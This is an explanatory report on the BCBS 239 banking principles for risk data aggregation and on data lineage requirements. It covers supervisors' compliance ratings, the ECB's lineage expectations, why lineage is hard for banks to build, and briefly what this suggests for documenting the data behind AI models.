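# What banks' slow progress on data lineage predicts for AI audits

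## What were banks asked to do, and what is data lineage?

In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets global standards for bank regulation, published *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, usually called BCBS 239. Eleven of its fourteen principles set out how a large bank should gather its data on risk and report it to the people who run the bank. The other three are for supervisors, the public authorities that examine banks and can order them to correct failings. The world's largest banks had until January 2016 to comply. The Committee's progress report of November 2023 found that two of 31 had fully complied.

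Part of the difficulty is data lineage, the record of where a piece of data came from and every step that moved or changed it before somebody used it. Lawmakers now want comparable records from AI developers, so the banks' experience is relevant to what we can expect those developers to deliver.

### The failure behind the principles

In the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, many banks could not add up their exposures. An exposure is the amount a bank stands to lose if a borrower or trading partner fails. A large bank is a group of companies, and it may lend to a firm from one subsidiary, trade derivatives with it from another and hold its bonds in a third. Each subsidiary may run its own computer system and use its own customer number for the firm. To calculate the group's total exposure, the bank has to find each subsidiary's exposure, recognise that they all concern the same firm, convert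 them to one currency and add them up. The Basel Committee concluded that many banks could not do this quickly and accurately, and that some could not manage their risks properly as a result.

Supervisors had reached a similar view during the crisis. *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), a report by the Senior Supervisors Group, listed "inadequate and often fragmented technological infrastructures" among the weaknesses that had contributed to the crisis or been exposed by it. The group, made up of authorities from seven countries, had asked twenty global firms to grade their own practices against recent recommendations. The firms mostly reported full or partial compliance, but the supervisors judged these self-assessments too positive overall. They thought closing the gap would take considerable IT spending and a lasting commitment from management.

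In November 2011 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation across the major economies, called for supervisory expectations on data aggregation that the largest banks would have to meet by the start of 2016. The Basel Committee published its principles in January 2013. It warned that the work could receive "slower-track treatment" as memories of the financial crisis faded, because new systems were expensive and the benefits might arrive only in the long term.

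### Legal status and deadline

The Basel Committee has 45 members, made up of central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a web page of the Polish financial supervisor, KNF. Under the committee's *Charter*, its decisions have no legal force, and it relies on its members' commitment to put its standards into their national rules. BCBS 239 therefore does not bind banks until a national or regional authority applies it.

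In the euro area, the principles apply indirectly. The legal duty comes from national laws that implement an EU directive on capital requirements, which requires, in general terms, sound governance and adequate processes to identify, manage and report risk. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the area's most significant banks, uses BCBS 239 as a "benchmark of best practices" when it assesses them, according to its *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024). Strictly, a bank can breach the general duty but not the principles themselves.

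The January 2016 deadline applied to banks that the Financial Stability Board had named in November 2011 or November 2012 as global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), meaning banks whose failure could damage the world financial system. Banks added to the list later got three years from the date they were added. The Basel Committee also "strongly suggested" that national supervisors apply the principles, on a similar three-year schedule, to banks that matter mainly to one country's economy. In a footnote, it accepted that supervisors might have to relax the 2016 deadline in "very specific and exceptional circumstances", such as when a bank had outsourced data processing under a contract that ran past it. Banks had to meet all the aggregation and reporting principles at the same time, and could trade one off against another only in exceptional cases, such as an urgent request about a new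 kind of risk.

### What the 2013 text requires

"Risk data aggregation" means defining, gathering and processing risk data so that a bank can measure its performance against the amount of risk it is willing to take. Two of the eleven principles for banks come closest to lineage.

Under Principle 2, which covers data architecture, a bank should have integrated data taxonomies, meaning definitions and categories that fit together across the whole group. It should also keep metadata, which is information about the data, such as a field's meaning and format. It should use single identifiers or unified naming conventions for customers, accounts, legal entities and counterparties (the other parties to its trades). A bank may use several data models if it has robust automated procedures for reconciling them. Each set of risk data needs owners on both the business and technology sides, who make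 sure there are controls throughout the data's life.

Principle 3 deals with accuracy, and it is more specific about the work:

- A bank should reconcile its risk data with its sources, including the accounting records where appropriate. To reconcile is to compare two sets of figures and explain the differences.
- It should have a "dictionary" of the concepts it uses, as a precondition for everything else, so that a word like "exposure" means the same thing in every department.
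- It should document and explain all of its aggregation processes, automated or manual. For a manual workaround the documentation should cover why the workaround is appropriate, how far the accuracy of the result depends on it, and what the bank proposes to do to reduce its effect.
- It should "strive towards" a single authoritative source for each type of risk.

The last item is less strict than the others. A supervisor can check whether a dictionary exists, but a bank can strive towards a single source for ten years without reaching one. Principle 3 also permits spreadsheets if the bank consistently applies effective controls to them.

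Under the materiality rule in paragraph 23, a bank may omit information from data and reports only "exceptionally", and only if the omission does not affect decisions in the bank. An omission fails this test if the board or senior managers would have judged differently with the correct information. The bank must consider the type of risk and the possible future effect of the missing information as well as its size, and must be able to explain each omission to its supervisor. Paragraph 23 does not cover how finely a bank should document the route its data took.

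No paragraph of the 2013 text directly asks for data lineage, and the word "lineage" appears nowhere in it. The word is also absent from the version that the Basel Committee (2019) put into its consolidated rulebook, where the requirements are nearly the same. Together, the requirements do imply something like lineage, because a bank can hardly explain every aggregation process and reconcile its figures with their sources without knowing which way the data travelled. But either one diagram of the bank's computer systems or a map of every column in every table might pass as an explanation of a process, and the two cost very different amounts to produce.

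### How lineage became an explicit demand

Supervisors were using the term by 2016, when the ECB started a review of 25 banks against BCBS 239 that included a "data lineage" exercise for credit risk. A written definition came later, in a guide the ECB put out for consultation in July 2023. The draft received 308 comments, and the ECB published the final version in May 2024.

The argument over lineage in that consultation was mostly about how detailed it had to be, and the ECB's *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation* gives both sides. Associations of cooperative and German banks, together with the German lender DZ Bank, welcomed the explicit mention of lineage because it removed ambiguities in the 2013 paper. They asked the ECB to confirm that banks could keep documenting data flows at the level of whole systems, but the ECB refused. The European Banking Federation argued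 that no large bank could keep complete, current lineage for all its data, given hundreds of sources and reports and the many-to-many links between them. It proposed that banks maintain diagrams of their systems and trace the detailed lineage when needed. The ECB replied that tracing lineage on request takes time and effort that a bank does not have in a crisis, and that a larger bank should have capabilities to match its size.

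In the final guide the ECB defines data lineage as "information about the movement and transformation of data from front (capture) to end". Capture is the point where data enters the bank's systems. The definition comes with six uses. Lineage should enable a bank to:

1. judge whether its data quality controls are sufficient and sit at the right points in the flow;
2. see how data definitions and taxonomies connect with one another;
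3. make sure that fields still fit the reporting requirements and definitions after a system loads or transforms them;
4. find the data points it needs for an unplanned report;
5. trace an error back to its source in good time;
6. let outside validators follow the data for themselves.

The ECB expects "complete and up-to-date data lineages on data attribute level", from capture through every extraction, transformation and loading. In practice, an attribute is often one column of a table. The expectation applies only to key risk indicators, such as the figures a bank checks against its own risk limits, and to the critical data elements used to produce them, which are the data items that directly or significantly affect an indicator's value. Each bank draws up its own list of indicators, subject to a minimum that the ECB sets.

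The ECB's claim that the guide "does not impose new requirements" is only partly convincing. The ECB relied on it to refuse banks extra time, because they had known the principles since 2013. The purposes of lineage do follow from the 2013 text, but that text doesn't mention the attribute level or an expectation that a complete map be ready at all times. The scope has also widened. In 2013 the Basel Committee wrote that banks "may also benefit" from applying the principles to financial and supervisory reporting, while the ECB now recommends that a bank's data governance framework cover both as a minimum. The ECB's own replies in the feedback statement are not quite consistent. It wrote in one that the granularity of lineage depends on a bank's internal set-up, and in another that lineage at system level does not meet its expectations. A bank that had spent the intervening years carefully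 mapping its systems could reasonably feel that the requirements had changed. In one respect, though, the ECB asks for less than the 2013 text. It confined detailed lineage to the most important figures, whereas the 2013 documentation requirement covers every aggregation process.

The Basel Committee has since also adopted the word "lineage". *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), a newsletter the Committee describes as informational and not as new guidance, calls lineage a "challenging component of BCBS 239".

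### One exposure, traced

An invented example shows what the different levels of detail mean in practice. It uses total exposure to a large corporate borrower because that comes first on the Basel Committee's list of critical risks for which banks must be able to produce figures quickly in a crisis.

Suppose the American subsidiary of a German bank has lent a shipping company $220 million. A clerk enters the loan in the subsidiary's loan system. Overnight, a program converts the amount to €198 million, at €0.90 to the dollar. The company has just repaid $20 million, which the loan system does not show yet, so an analyst at head office subtracts €18 million in a spreadsheet, leaving €180 million. The group database adds €120 million that the parent bank has lent to the same company and €50 million of derivatives exposure. The board report shows a total of €350 million.

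| Step | System-level lineage | Table-level lineage | Attribute-level lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan entry | The US loan system is the source | The table "loans" is the source | The column "outstanding_usd" in "loans" is the source; the US lending desk owns it |
| Currency conversion | The loan system feeds the risk system | "loans" and "fx_rates" feed "exposures" | "outstanding_usd" times "usd_to_eur" gives "amount_eur" |
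| Spreadsheet correction | The risk system feeds a spreadsheet, if anyone has registered it | "exposures" and the sheet "corrections" feed "adjusted" | "amount_eur" minus "unbooked_repayment" gives "adjusted_eur"; a manual step, with the analyst's name and reason |
| Group database | The spreadsheet and two other systems feed the group database | "adjusted", "parent_loans" and "derivatives" feed "group_exposure" | The sum of three amount columns, for rows with the same "borrower_id", gives "total_eur" |
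| Board report | The group database feeds the report | "group_exposure" feeds the credit page | "total_eur" fills the line "total exposure" |

A month later the loan system records the repayment, and the outstanding loan falls to $200 million, or €180 million at the same exchange rate. But nobody deletes the correction, so the spreadsheet subtracts €18 million a second time, and the board sees €332 million when the true figure is still €350 million.

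With system-level lineage, an investigator knows which systems to look in but has to search each one. Table-level lineage narrows the search to a few tables, and she might notice the sheet "corrections". With attribute-level lineage, she can read the formula, see that it deducts a repayment on the assumption that the loan system has not booked it, and check whether that is still true. Even then, someone has to look for the error, or the bank has to add an automatic check at that step, which is the first of the ECB's six uses.

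The example also shows why Principle 2 calls for consistent identifiers. The group database can add the three amounts only if the shipping company has the same "borrower_id" in all three sources, or somebody maintains a table that matches the different IDs.

For indicators within its scope, the ECB expects somewhat more than the last column of the table shows. It says lineage documentation should cover every movement or transformation of the data, the systems involved (including spreadsheets and other tools staff have built themselves), any manual steps, the quality controls at each stage, and the people responsible for the data and the systems. Someone has to update the documentation whenever a column, a formula or an owner changes.

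### Lineage, provenance and traceability

These three words have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. Lineage is the record of the route data takes, as in the table above. Provenance is the wider record of data's origin, ownership and permissions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni et al., 2026) describes it as including lineage, along with who created the data, under what authority and with what rights attached. For the shipping loan, provenance would include the signed loan contract and any legal limits on sending the customer's details from the United States to Germany.

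Traceability is the ability to follow a result back to its inputs, or an input forward to its results. A bank can have traceability without keeping lineage if it reconstructs a figure's path on request, which is slow and costs money. The ECB wants the record to exist before anyone asks for it, and its dispute with the banks is about this difference. The Basel Committee's newsletter treats the two terms as synonyms.

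The same question applies to AI developers. A trained model, like a board report, is built from data that came from many sources and changed in many steps, and authorities have begun to require developers to document that data. The emphasis may differ, however. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that, for a model trained on text collected from the web, which pages the developer used matters less than whether it obtained them lawfully, which is a question of provenance.

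## How close have banks come to meeting the standard?

The Basel Committee has published supervisors' ratings of the largest banks four times since the January 2016 deadline. In each, at most three banks were rated fully compliant.

| Report published | Period assessed | Banks assessed | Banks in full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | 2016 | G-SIBs named in 2011 and 2012 | 1 |
| June 2018 | 2017 | 30 | 3 |
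| April 2020 | End of 2018 | 34 | 0 |
| November 2023 | June 2022 | 31 | 2 |

The last three rows come from the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2018) and its 2020 and 2023 reports of the same title. The first row comes from the Committee's March 2017 statement that "only one bank fully complied with the principles", as quoted by the trade publication A-Team Insight. The Committee has not issued a progress report since November 2023, so the latest public count describes banks as they were four and a half years ago.

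### Who gives the ratings

Between 2013 and 2015 the Committee relied on banks' assessments of themselves. Since 2016 it has asked each bank's supervisor to fill in a common questionnaire and to rate the bank on each of the eleven principles:

- 4, fully compliant: the bank's existing systems and processes fully achieve the aim of the principle.
- 3, largely compliant: the bank needs to take only minor actions.
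- 2, materially non-compliant: the bank needs to take significant actions.
- 1: the bank has not implemented the principle.

In the table, a bank is fully compliant if it was rated 4 on all eleven principles. The Committee publishes totals and averages but keeps individual banks' ratings confidential.

Supervisors have wide discretion in rating banks. The Committee decided against a quantitative benchmark because it judged that banks differ too much in structure and risk, so no rule fixes how many errors or manual steps separate a 3 from a 4. Seven supervisory regimes rated the 30 banks in 2017, and a 4 from one may not equal a 4 from another. One supervisor changed its 2016 ratings after the Committee had published them. Some jurisdictions never put the principles into their national rules, so their ratings measure progress towards a standard that banks have no legal duty to meet.

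In 2020 the Basel Committee published examples of good practice from banks rated 3 or 4, along with failings that supervisors had found. The better banks had a data dictionary and a single repository for each type of risk, and they documented their controls over manual steps. One failing was inconsistent customer codes within a single bank, which would have stopped anyone from adding up the shipping company's three exposures. Some banks had no data dictionary for operational risk. Others took so long to gather the data and approve the report that the figures were out of date by the time they reached the reader.

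### Why the count fell from three to none

The sample for the 2020 report included every bank from the 2018 report, plus four that had joined the G-SIB list later. The three banks that had been fully compliant must therefore each have dropped from a rating of 4 on at least one principle.

The Committee attributed the downgrades partly to changes at the banks, which had become more aware of the problem, analysed their data in more depth and widened the scope of their projects. Many had started to apply the principles to financial and regulatory reporting as well as to risk reports, which gave them more systems to repair. The Committee also noted that supervisors were using more detailed methods as they gained experience, and that some had refined what they expected of banks.

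Some evidence suggests that closer inspection alone can lower a bank's rating. In 2018, the Basel Committee reported that what banks told supervisors from a distance could be "surprisingly different" from what inspectors saw on site. For example, a bank might describe a process as automated, and an inspector might then find an employee correcting the output by hand every morning. The bank's rating would fall even though its data had not become worse.

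The count is also a poor guide to whether banks in general were improving. Between the 2018 and 2020 reports, it fell from three to none, yet the average rating rose on every principle and no bank received a 1 on any principle. Between the 2020 and 2023 reports, it rose from none to two, while the average rating fell for governance, timeliness and the accuracy of reports, and barely moved for completeness, adaptability and clarity.

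On governance (Principle 1), for example, more banks were rated 4 in 2022 than in 2019, but more were also rated 2, and one bank dropped to a 1. In its 2023 report, the Basel Committee judged that ratings had generally improved since 2017 but that the changes since 2019 were mixed. It said some of the variation might come from more intrusive supervision in certain jurisdictions and from weaknesses exposed by the pandemic. The published figures cannot show how much of the apparent standstill is due to stricter marking, because the banks and the marking changed at the same time.

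### How severe is a test of all eleven principles?

A bank that needs one minor improvement on one principle is not in full compliance, and neither is a bank that needs major work on all of them. The measure is severe for arithmetical reasons too. Suppose that each bank had a 78% chance of a 4 on each principle, and that its result on one principle had no connection with its results on the others. The share of banks with eleven 4s would be

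0.78¹¹ ≈ 0.065

or 6.5%, which is almost exactly two banks in 31. On these assumptions the average bank would have fully met between eight and nine of the eleven principles, and the count of two would be very misleading.

A bank's results on different principles are connected, however. The Committee treats governance and data architecture as preconditions for the other nine principles, and a bank with fragmented systems is likely to score lower on accuracy, timeliness and adaptability together. When good and bad results cluster in the same banks, two banks can be fully compliant with far fewer 4s overall. In the extreme case, only those two banks would have any 4s, and the share of banks with a 4 on each principle would be 6.5% instead of 78%.

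The average ratings that the Committee published in 2018 make it possible to check which picture is closer to the truth.

| Principle | Average rating, 2016 | Average rating, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Governance | 2.83 | 2.90 |
| 2. Data architecture and IT | 2.60 | 2.73 |
| 3. Accuracy and integrity of data | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 4. Completeness | 2.93 | 2.90 |
| 5. Timeliness | 2.73 | 2.87 |
| 6. Adaptability | 2.90 | 2.90 |
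| 7. Accuracy of reports | 2.77 | 2.73 |
| 8. Comprehensiveness | 3.00 | 3.03 |
| 9. Clarity and usefulness | 3.10 | 3.03 |
| 10. Frequency | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| 11. Distribution | 3.37 | 3.33 |

Three of 30 banks were fully compliant in 2017, meaning they scored 4 on all eleven principles. The mean score across all banks and principles was 2.91, up from 2.89 a year earlier, and the other 27 banks averaged 2.79. Averages for individual principles ranged from 2.60 to 3.33. If scores on the principles were independent, about 81% of banks would need a 4 on each principle for three of 30 to be fully compliant. Each principle would then average about 3.81 if the remaining banks scored 3.

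A typical large bank in 2017 was therefore somewhat short of "largely compliant". That is better than one might assume from "three out of 30", but well below narrowly missing full compliance.

Average ratings can hide progress at individual banks. The Committee cited one bank that went from no ratings of 4 in 2016 to four in 2017. Ratings may also lag behind the work, since system projects take several years and supervisors want to see the results before they raise a rating.

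The second and third rows matter most for lineage, since those principles come closest to requiring it. Principle 3 had the lowest average and did not improve between the two years. Its average implies that at least eight of the 30 banks scored below 3, and if none scored 1, at least 15 scored 2. Principle 2 tied for second lowest with the accuracy of reports. Banks did best at distribution, which means getting reports to the right people while keeping them confidential.

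Compliance later improved. In the 2020 report, nine banks were materially non-compliant with Principle 2, so about three-quarters of the sample had a 3 or a 4. According to the Basel Committee, most banks were largely or fully compliant across the principles by June 2022, though there was still no principle on which every bank had a 4.

The Committee does not rate lineage separately, so we have to judge progress from the supervisors' comments. In 2020 they listed better data lineage as one of the notable improvements. In 2023 they found that several banks still lacked a common taxonomy and complete lineage, which made it harder to harmonise systems and detect defects in the data. Many banks that had come to see their data as an asset also still had to complete their lineage.

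### Forecasts and outcomes

Supervisors and banks have repeatedly expected the work to finish sooner than it did. In the 2016 assessment, supervisors expected 11 banks to comply fully by the end of 2017, but only three did. The Basel Committee attributed the longer timelines partly to banks underestimating the effort, especially the time needed to deal with old IT systems, and partly to supervisors' higher expectations.

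A later set of dates fared no better. In the 2020 report, the Basel Committee gave the expected date of full compliance for all 34 banks:

| Expected date | Number of banks |
|---|---|
| By 2019 | 10 |
| By 2020 | 13 |
| By 2021 | 6 |
| After 2021 | 5 |

Of 34 banks, 29 (85%) were due to comply by 2021. As of June 2022, two of 31 banks had complied.

Four Chinese banks were only in the first sample and Toronto-Dominion Bank was only in the second, but this makes little difference. Thirty banks appear in both samples, and at least 25 of those were due to comply by 2021, even if the 29 banks with that deadline included all four Chinese banks. At most two of them were in full compliance in June 2022.

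A more serious complication is that the dates may not all refer to full compliance. The Committee's table is headed "full compliance", but in the text beside it the Committee counted banks that expected to be either largely or completely finished by the end of 2020. If some banks gave dates for being largely compliant, their forecasts were closer to correct, because most banks had ratings of 3 and 4 by June 2022. The standard also changed as supervisors learned to look more closely, so a bank could have completed everything it planned in 2019 and still have failed the 2022 assessment.

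These qualifications explain some of the gap, but they do not make the forecasts useful. Supervisors completed the survey behind the 2020 dates three years after the original deadline, when no bank was in full compliance and they had already seen an earlier forecast fail. The ten banks due to comply by 2019 had at most about a year left, which should have been short enough to predict. Even if the ten included all four Chinese banks, leaving only six with a rating for June 2022, at least four of those six were still not in full compliance.

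### Banks that called themselves compliant

Banks usually rated their own progress more highly than their supervisors did. In 2023, the Basel Committee described banks that considered themselves fully compliant, in some cases since several assessments earlier, while they were running multi-year programmes to fix systemic data problems.

The Committee's explanation is that most of these banks read the principles narrowly and treated their wider data problems as a separate matter. The framework makes this possible because each bank defines the scope of its own compliance, including which reports and data the principles cover, and the materiality rule lets it leave out information that would not affect a decision. In 2016, supervisors found banks struggling to set acceptable materiality thresholds, but did not prescribe any because they thought the right threshold depended on each bank's business.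 A bank that gets all twenty risk reports in its programme right can honestly call itself compliant, even if its supervisor thinks the programme should have covered sixty.

Supervisors doubted banks' self-assessments even before the principles existed. In 2009, the Senior Supervisors Group thought large firms' assessments of themselves were too positive. The Committee gave a similar warning in 2018 about smaller banks that matter mainly to one country's economy. These banks seemed to have made some progress, and may have had an easier task because their business was simpler. But part of the evidence came from their own assessments, which the Committee said "could be overly optimistic".

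### What the ECB found when it tested banks

The ECB's evidence is useful because some of it comes from tests. Besides the lineage exercise, its 2016 review of 25 banks included a fire drill, in which a supervisor asks for specific data at short notice and checks what arrives and when. Some reports took at least 40 working days, or about two months. A large bank's exposures can change completely in that time, so a report that slow would be of little use to managers in a crisis.

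The ECB published its findings in May 2018, a month before the Basel Committee's report. Mondaq's *BCBS 239* (2018), a commentary on the two, described their similarities as "striking" and the gaps in compliance as "significant and widespread". The two reports are not fully independent, since the ECB supervises about a third of the banks in the Basel sample and presumably supplied their ratings. But a fire drill, unlike a questionnaire, tests whether a bank can deliver a figure on deadline, and a bank may fail that test even if it has approved every policy and appointed every data owner.

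The ECB carried out on-site inspections between 2022 and 2024 and added targeted reviews in 2024. In its supervisory priorities for 2025 to 2027, the ECB (2024) listed risk data among the old shortcomings that banks had to fix, and wrote that some banks were still behind "despite long-standing engagement with supervisors and acknowledged improvements". According to the audit and consulting firm Forvis Mazars, risk data was again among the main deficiencies in the ECB's annual review of banks for 2025. The law firm A&L Goodbody reported that for 2026 to 2028 the ECB planned further reviews of banks' progress and targeted inspections, some to follow up severe findings from earlier ones. *Resilience Redefined*, a summary of the same priorities by the consultancy Grant Thornton, says the ECB started a system-wide strategy because it had pointed out slow progress so often.

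The ECB published the results of its 2026 review on 19 November. trend.at's *EZB* (2026), an Austrian news report, reports that the ECB imposed new qualitative measures, which are orders to correct a weakness rather than demands for more capital, on 78 banks during the year. Of these measures, 33% concerned credit risk, 24% internal governance and 12% operational risk. Their main targets included weaknesses in risk data aggregation and reporting, the handling of bad loans and the effectiveness of boards.

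The ECB issued about half as many new measures as in 2025. It also announced that it now gives priority to material weaknesses and serious concerns, so the drop may reflect fewer orders about small problems rather than improvement by banks. Risk data remained a main target after this change, which suggests that the ECB still considers the problem serious.

*ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the same review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and poor scores at nearly three-quarters. These figures cover cyber security and information technology in general and have little to do with lineage. The 92% is therefore not a failure rate for BCBS 239, although weak IT does make good risk data harder to produce.

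The ECB's results also cover different banks from the Basel count. Most of the 78 banks are not G-SIBs, and the ECB does not publish a rating for each principle, so its results can't be used to update the Basel figure of two of 31. The results do show that supervisors were still finding deficiencies in risk data in 2026, ten years after the deadline for the largest banks.

### Did partial compliance help in a crisis?

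The principles were meant to let banks know their risks in a crisis, so how banks performed in one matters more than their ratings. The Covid-19 pandemic was the first large test. Regulators asked for detailed information that banks did not normally report, and asked for it more often than usual. The Basel Committee wrote in its 2023 report that some banks struggled to adapt and fell back on manual reporting, which took a lot of work and might not have been sustainable in a longer crisis.

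Banks improvised with manual work that the principles were meant to make unnecessary. It was a workable substitute for a time, though, and the Committee gave no example of a bank that suffered a large loss in the pandemic because it could not add up its exposures. Supervisors could watch banks' reporting almost in real time, and they mostly saw weaknesses they already knew about, along with some new ones.

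A narrower test came in March 2021, when Archegos Capital Management, an American investment firm, defaulted on its trades with several large banks. Credit Suisse alone lost about $5.5 billion. Such exposures can grow within days when markets are volatile, so a bank needs current figures for each trading partner. The Committee used the case to argue for accurate, comprehensive and timely risk measures. It also described an unnamed bank that had mainly reported risk for the group as a whole, and realised after recent stress events that it needed ready access to its exposures to individual trading partners.

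Several of the Committee's other case studies suggest that unfinished work still has practical benefits. One bank can now combine data on single transactions from all its subsidiaries. Another reduced the manual workarounds it needed to add up its subsidiaries' figures. At a third, anyone unsure what a data point means can ask its named owner. These gains are plausible, and none required a 4 on every principle. But supervisors chose the examples to illustrate a range of practices, and the Committee gave no before-and-after measurements. The case studies therefore cannot show how common such gains were, or whether they led to better decisions about risk.

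Credit Suisse shows why a stronger conclusion is hard to reach. It was one of the 31 banks that supervisors rated on the data of June 2022, and nine months later it agreed to be rescued by UBS. Because the ratings are confidential, outsiders cannot check whether its data was worse than that of banks that survived. Even a low rating would not show that poor data caused the losses, because managers who neglect their data may also neglect their risks, and that neglect could cause both the low rating and the losses. Good data also does not help if the people who receive it fail to act on it.

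The ratings also depend partly on how banks fared in crises. Supervisors learned about weaknesses from the pandemic, and the Committee thought this might explain some of the changes in ratings since 2019. If banks that struggled in 2020 had low ratings in 2022, their struggles may have led to the low ratings. Government support makes the evidence from the pandemic even harder to interpret, because it protected borrowers and therefore also protected lenders that didn't know their own exposures well.

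A better test would compare each bank's ratings from the end of 2018, before any of these events, with how long it took to answer the same request from its supervisor in the spring of 2020. Supervisors should have the records to do this, but the Committee's 2023 report contains no such comparison.

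## Why is lineage hard for a bank to build and keep current?

To record the route its data takes, a bank has to find out what its computer systems do, then update the record as they change. Since 2018, supervisors have given much the same reasons for slow progress. Some are technical, such as old systems and spreadsheets, and others are organisational, such as data that nobody owns. Supervisors have not measured how much delay each causes, so the order below is not a ranking.

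### Old systems and mergers

Large banks often built separate systems for each kind of report. The risk department, the accountants and the team that files regulatory returns may each take a copy of the same loan, at different times of day, and apply different rules to it. The bank then has to document the route the data takes to each copy, and find out why the totals disagree. The ECB's *Report on the Thematic Review on effective risk data aggregation* (2018), which gives the results of its 2016 review of 25 banks, blamed this arrangement for duplicated systems, expensive reconciliation and a higher risk of error.

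The rules inside an old system can be hard to discover. *Sustaining the value of data lineage*, a paper by EY, which sells advice on BCBS 239, describes "tribal knowledge" of data flows held mainly by long-serving employees. In the shipping company example, the person who wrote the program that converts the American loan to euros may have retired years ago. If she left no documentation, an analyst has to read the code to learn which exchange rate it uses.

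Some systems also pass on too little detail. The ECB found banks whose risk platforms could not handle single transactions for individual customers. If a subsidiary sends head office only a total, head office can trace a figure only as far as the subsidiary. The Basel Committee reported in 2023 that several banks had since begun to collect individual transactions. One of them first listed its reporting processes and the technology behind each to find the data flows and bottlenecks, then upgraded its main system. The hard parts were the cost of handling so much data and creating a common dictionary that would suit both the group and each subsidiary.

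Mergers add systems, because an acquired bank brings its own loan system, customer numbers and definitions. Moving everything to the buyer's systems is expensive and risky, so both banks' systems may run side by side for years. In 2020 the Basel Committee reported that mergers had made it harder for banks to harmonise their IT, and that some banks had bought or sold businesses without always considering the effect on critical data.

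In one case study in the Basel Committee's 2023 report, a bank had accumulated many data lakes, which are central stores that hold large volumes of data in its original form. Different parts of the group managed their lakes differently, and some of the data was duplicated or unused. The bank listed all the lakes, sorted them by business need and actual use, and wrote a decision tree for judging whether a task needed a data lake. A committee chaired by the chief executive checked progress every quarter. Local regulations, tight budgets and a shortage of experts made this harder, but the bank retired systems and greatly reduced the duplication. This probably helped its lineage too, because it had fewer systems to document.

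### Spreadsheets and manual corrections

A bank can keep the code of a program that applies the same rule every night, but a spreadsheet user can type a number over a formula and leave no trace of the formula. In its 2016 review, the ECB found cases where banks had neither documented manual changes to data nor made them traceable, so internal auditors could not reconstruct them. It also found "huge amounts of data" on printed paper, in scanned documents and in PDF and Word files.

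Manual corrections persist partly because banks often fail to correct errors at the source. The ECB's *Sound risk data reporting* (2025) describes this problem in its summary of early findings from inspections of about a third of the banks the ECB supervises directly. Staff had to correct the same errors again for the next report. This is understandable, since a correction at the source may require a change to another department's system, while an analyst can alter her own spreadsheet in minutes. The problem has continued since the inspections. Deloitte's *BCBS 239 benchmark survey 2026* (2026) found that many banks still lacked detailed lineage for the tools their staff build themselves. Deloitte sells advice on lineage projects, but its finding agrees with the supervisors'.

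The Basel Committee warned in 2020 that manual steps become less effective as a risk grows more complex or volatile, even with good controls. At one bank in the 2023 case studies, staff still decide on corrections to trading exposures, but they make them through a dedicated application, under a documented procedure, so the bank can see them. Its oversight committees review the number of manual adjustments and report critical levels to the chief risk officer.

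### Words with several meanings

A map of data flows can be correct and still mislead if departments use the same word differently. *Bridging RDARR and credit risk models* (Di Maria, Frasca and Girardi, 2026), written by three employees of the Italian bank UniCredit, gives the example of "exposure amount", which a bank may calculate differently for its capital requirements and its accounts. Anyone who traces a figure needs to know which amount it is. The paper therefore proposes linking each critical data element to a plain definition, its role in a particular calculation and the field where a system stores it.

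Banks and the ECB disagreed about how much uniformity this requires. In the 2023 consultation, the European Banking Federation argued that a single data architecture in every subsidiary was neither feasible nor desirable, because local managers and foreign regulators need data in their own form. The ECB replied that it was not insisting on one, but it did want fields with the same meaning to have the same name throughout the group, which would make tables for matching names unnecessary.

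One bank in the Basel case studies introduced a group-wide data dictionary with an inventory of key data elements. It also documents any material adjustment staff make to data after it leaves its source, and reviews these adjustments monthly.

### Data without an owner

The ECB concluded in 2018 that the weaknesses at the 25 banks came mainly from unclear responsibility for data quality. If nobody is responsible for a field, nobody has to document it or warn others when it changes.

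It is hard to name an owner for data that passes through several departments. In the shipping example, the lending desk enters the loan, a technology team runs the currency conversion and the risk department uses the total. Banking associations told the ECB that the full route was too long and complex for data owners alone to master. The ECB responded by dividing ownership. The department that captures a piece of data owns it, and a department that calculates a new figure from it owns the new figure but not the inputs. The owners agree with one another, and with the people who use the data, on the quality each owner must deliver. The ECB does not want ownership of the original data to pass along the chain, because later owners might correct their own copy and leave the source wrong.

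Di Maria and colleagues also argue that no single role can credibly own lineage from end to end. They divide the work among the owners of the process, the data and the software, and recommend settling these roles before mapping starts. This order seems sensible, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for maintaining the map.

The Basel Committee describes a bank that appointed data owners for every stage of the data's route. It started with its main business and support areas and added smaller subsidiaries later. Owners who learn of a quality problem have to fix it, for example by adding a check. The chief executive chaired monthly meetings on the project. Another bank created a team, separate from the business lines, to check its risk reports and the data behind them. Its internal auditors still do their own reviews. Independent checks are useful for lineage because the people who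 drew a map find it hard to notice what they left out.

### Dependent projects and outside suppliers

Suppose a bank plans to replace its American loan system in two years. Any documentation it writes for the old system's columns will be discarded then, so a manager may reasonably postpone the work. If the replacement is late, the bank has to keep using an undocumented system. In 2020 the Basel Committee said that one reason for a lack of progress was that banks' work depended on new IT systems arriving. Unfinished systems had also delayed work on reconciling risk data. In 2023 the Committee found that several banks had not fully assessed how complex their projects were and how much those projects depended on one another.

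Outsourcing puts part of the data's route outside the bank. A bank can see what it sends to a supplier and what comes back, but it may not see the calculation in between. If the supplier changes its formula, the bank's lineage becomes wrong even though nothing at the bank has changed. The Basel Committee reported that some banks, as they outsourced more, had trouble ensuring that outsourced data work was accurate, timely and complete. The ECB now expects a bank's validation team to cover outsourced work too. The bank probably needs a contract that requires the supplier to explain its calculations and announce any changes.

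### Money and attention

According to the Basel Committee, banks' programmes were often underfunded, too narrow and given too little attention by boards and senior managers. This is partly because the cost of lineage appears in this year's budget, while much of the benefit is losses that never happen. The ECB notes that banks rarely keep systematic records of losses caused by poor data, so they may underestimate them. A director choosing between a lineage project and a new product usually has a revenue forecast only for the product.

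One bank in the case studies put a central data office in charge of its data standards, including those for lineage. The office reports to a board member who is ultimately responsible for data quality, and it measures progress against thresholds the board has approved.

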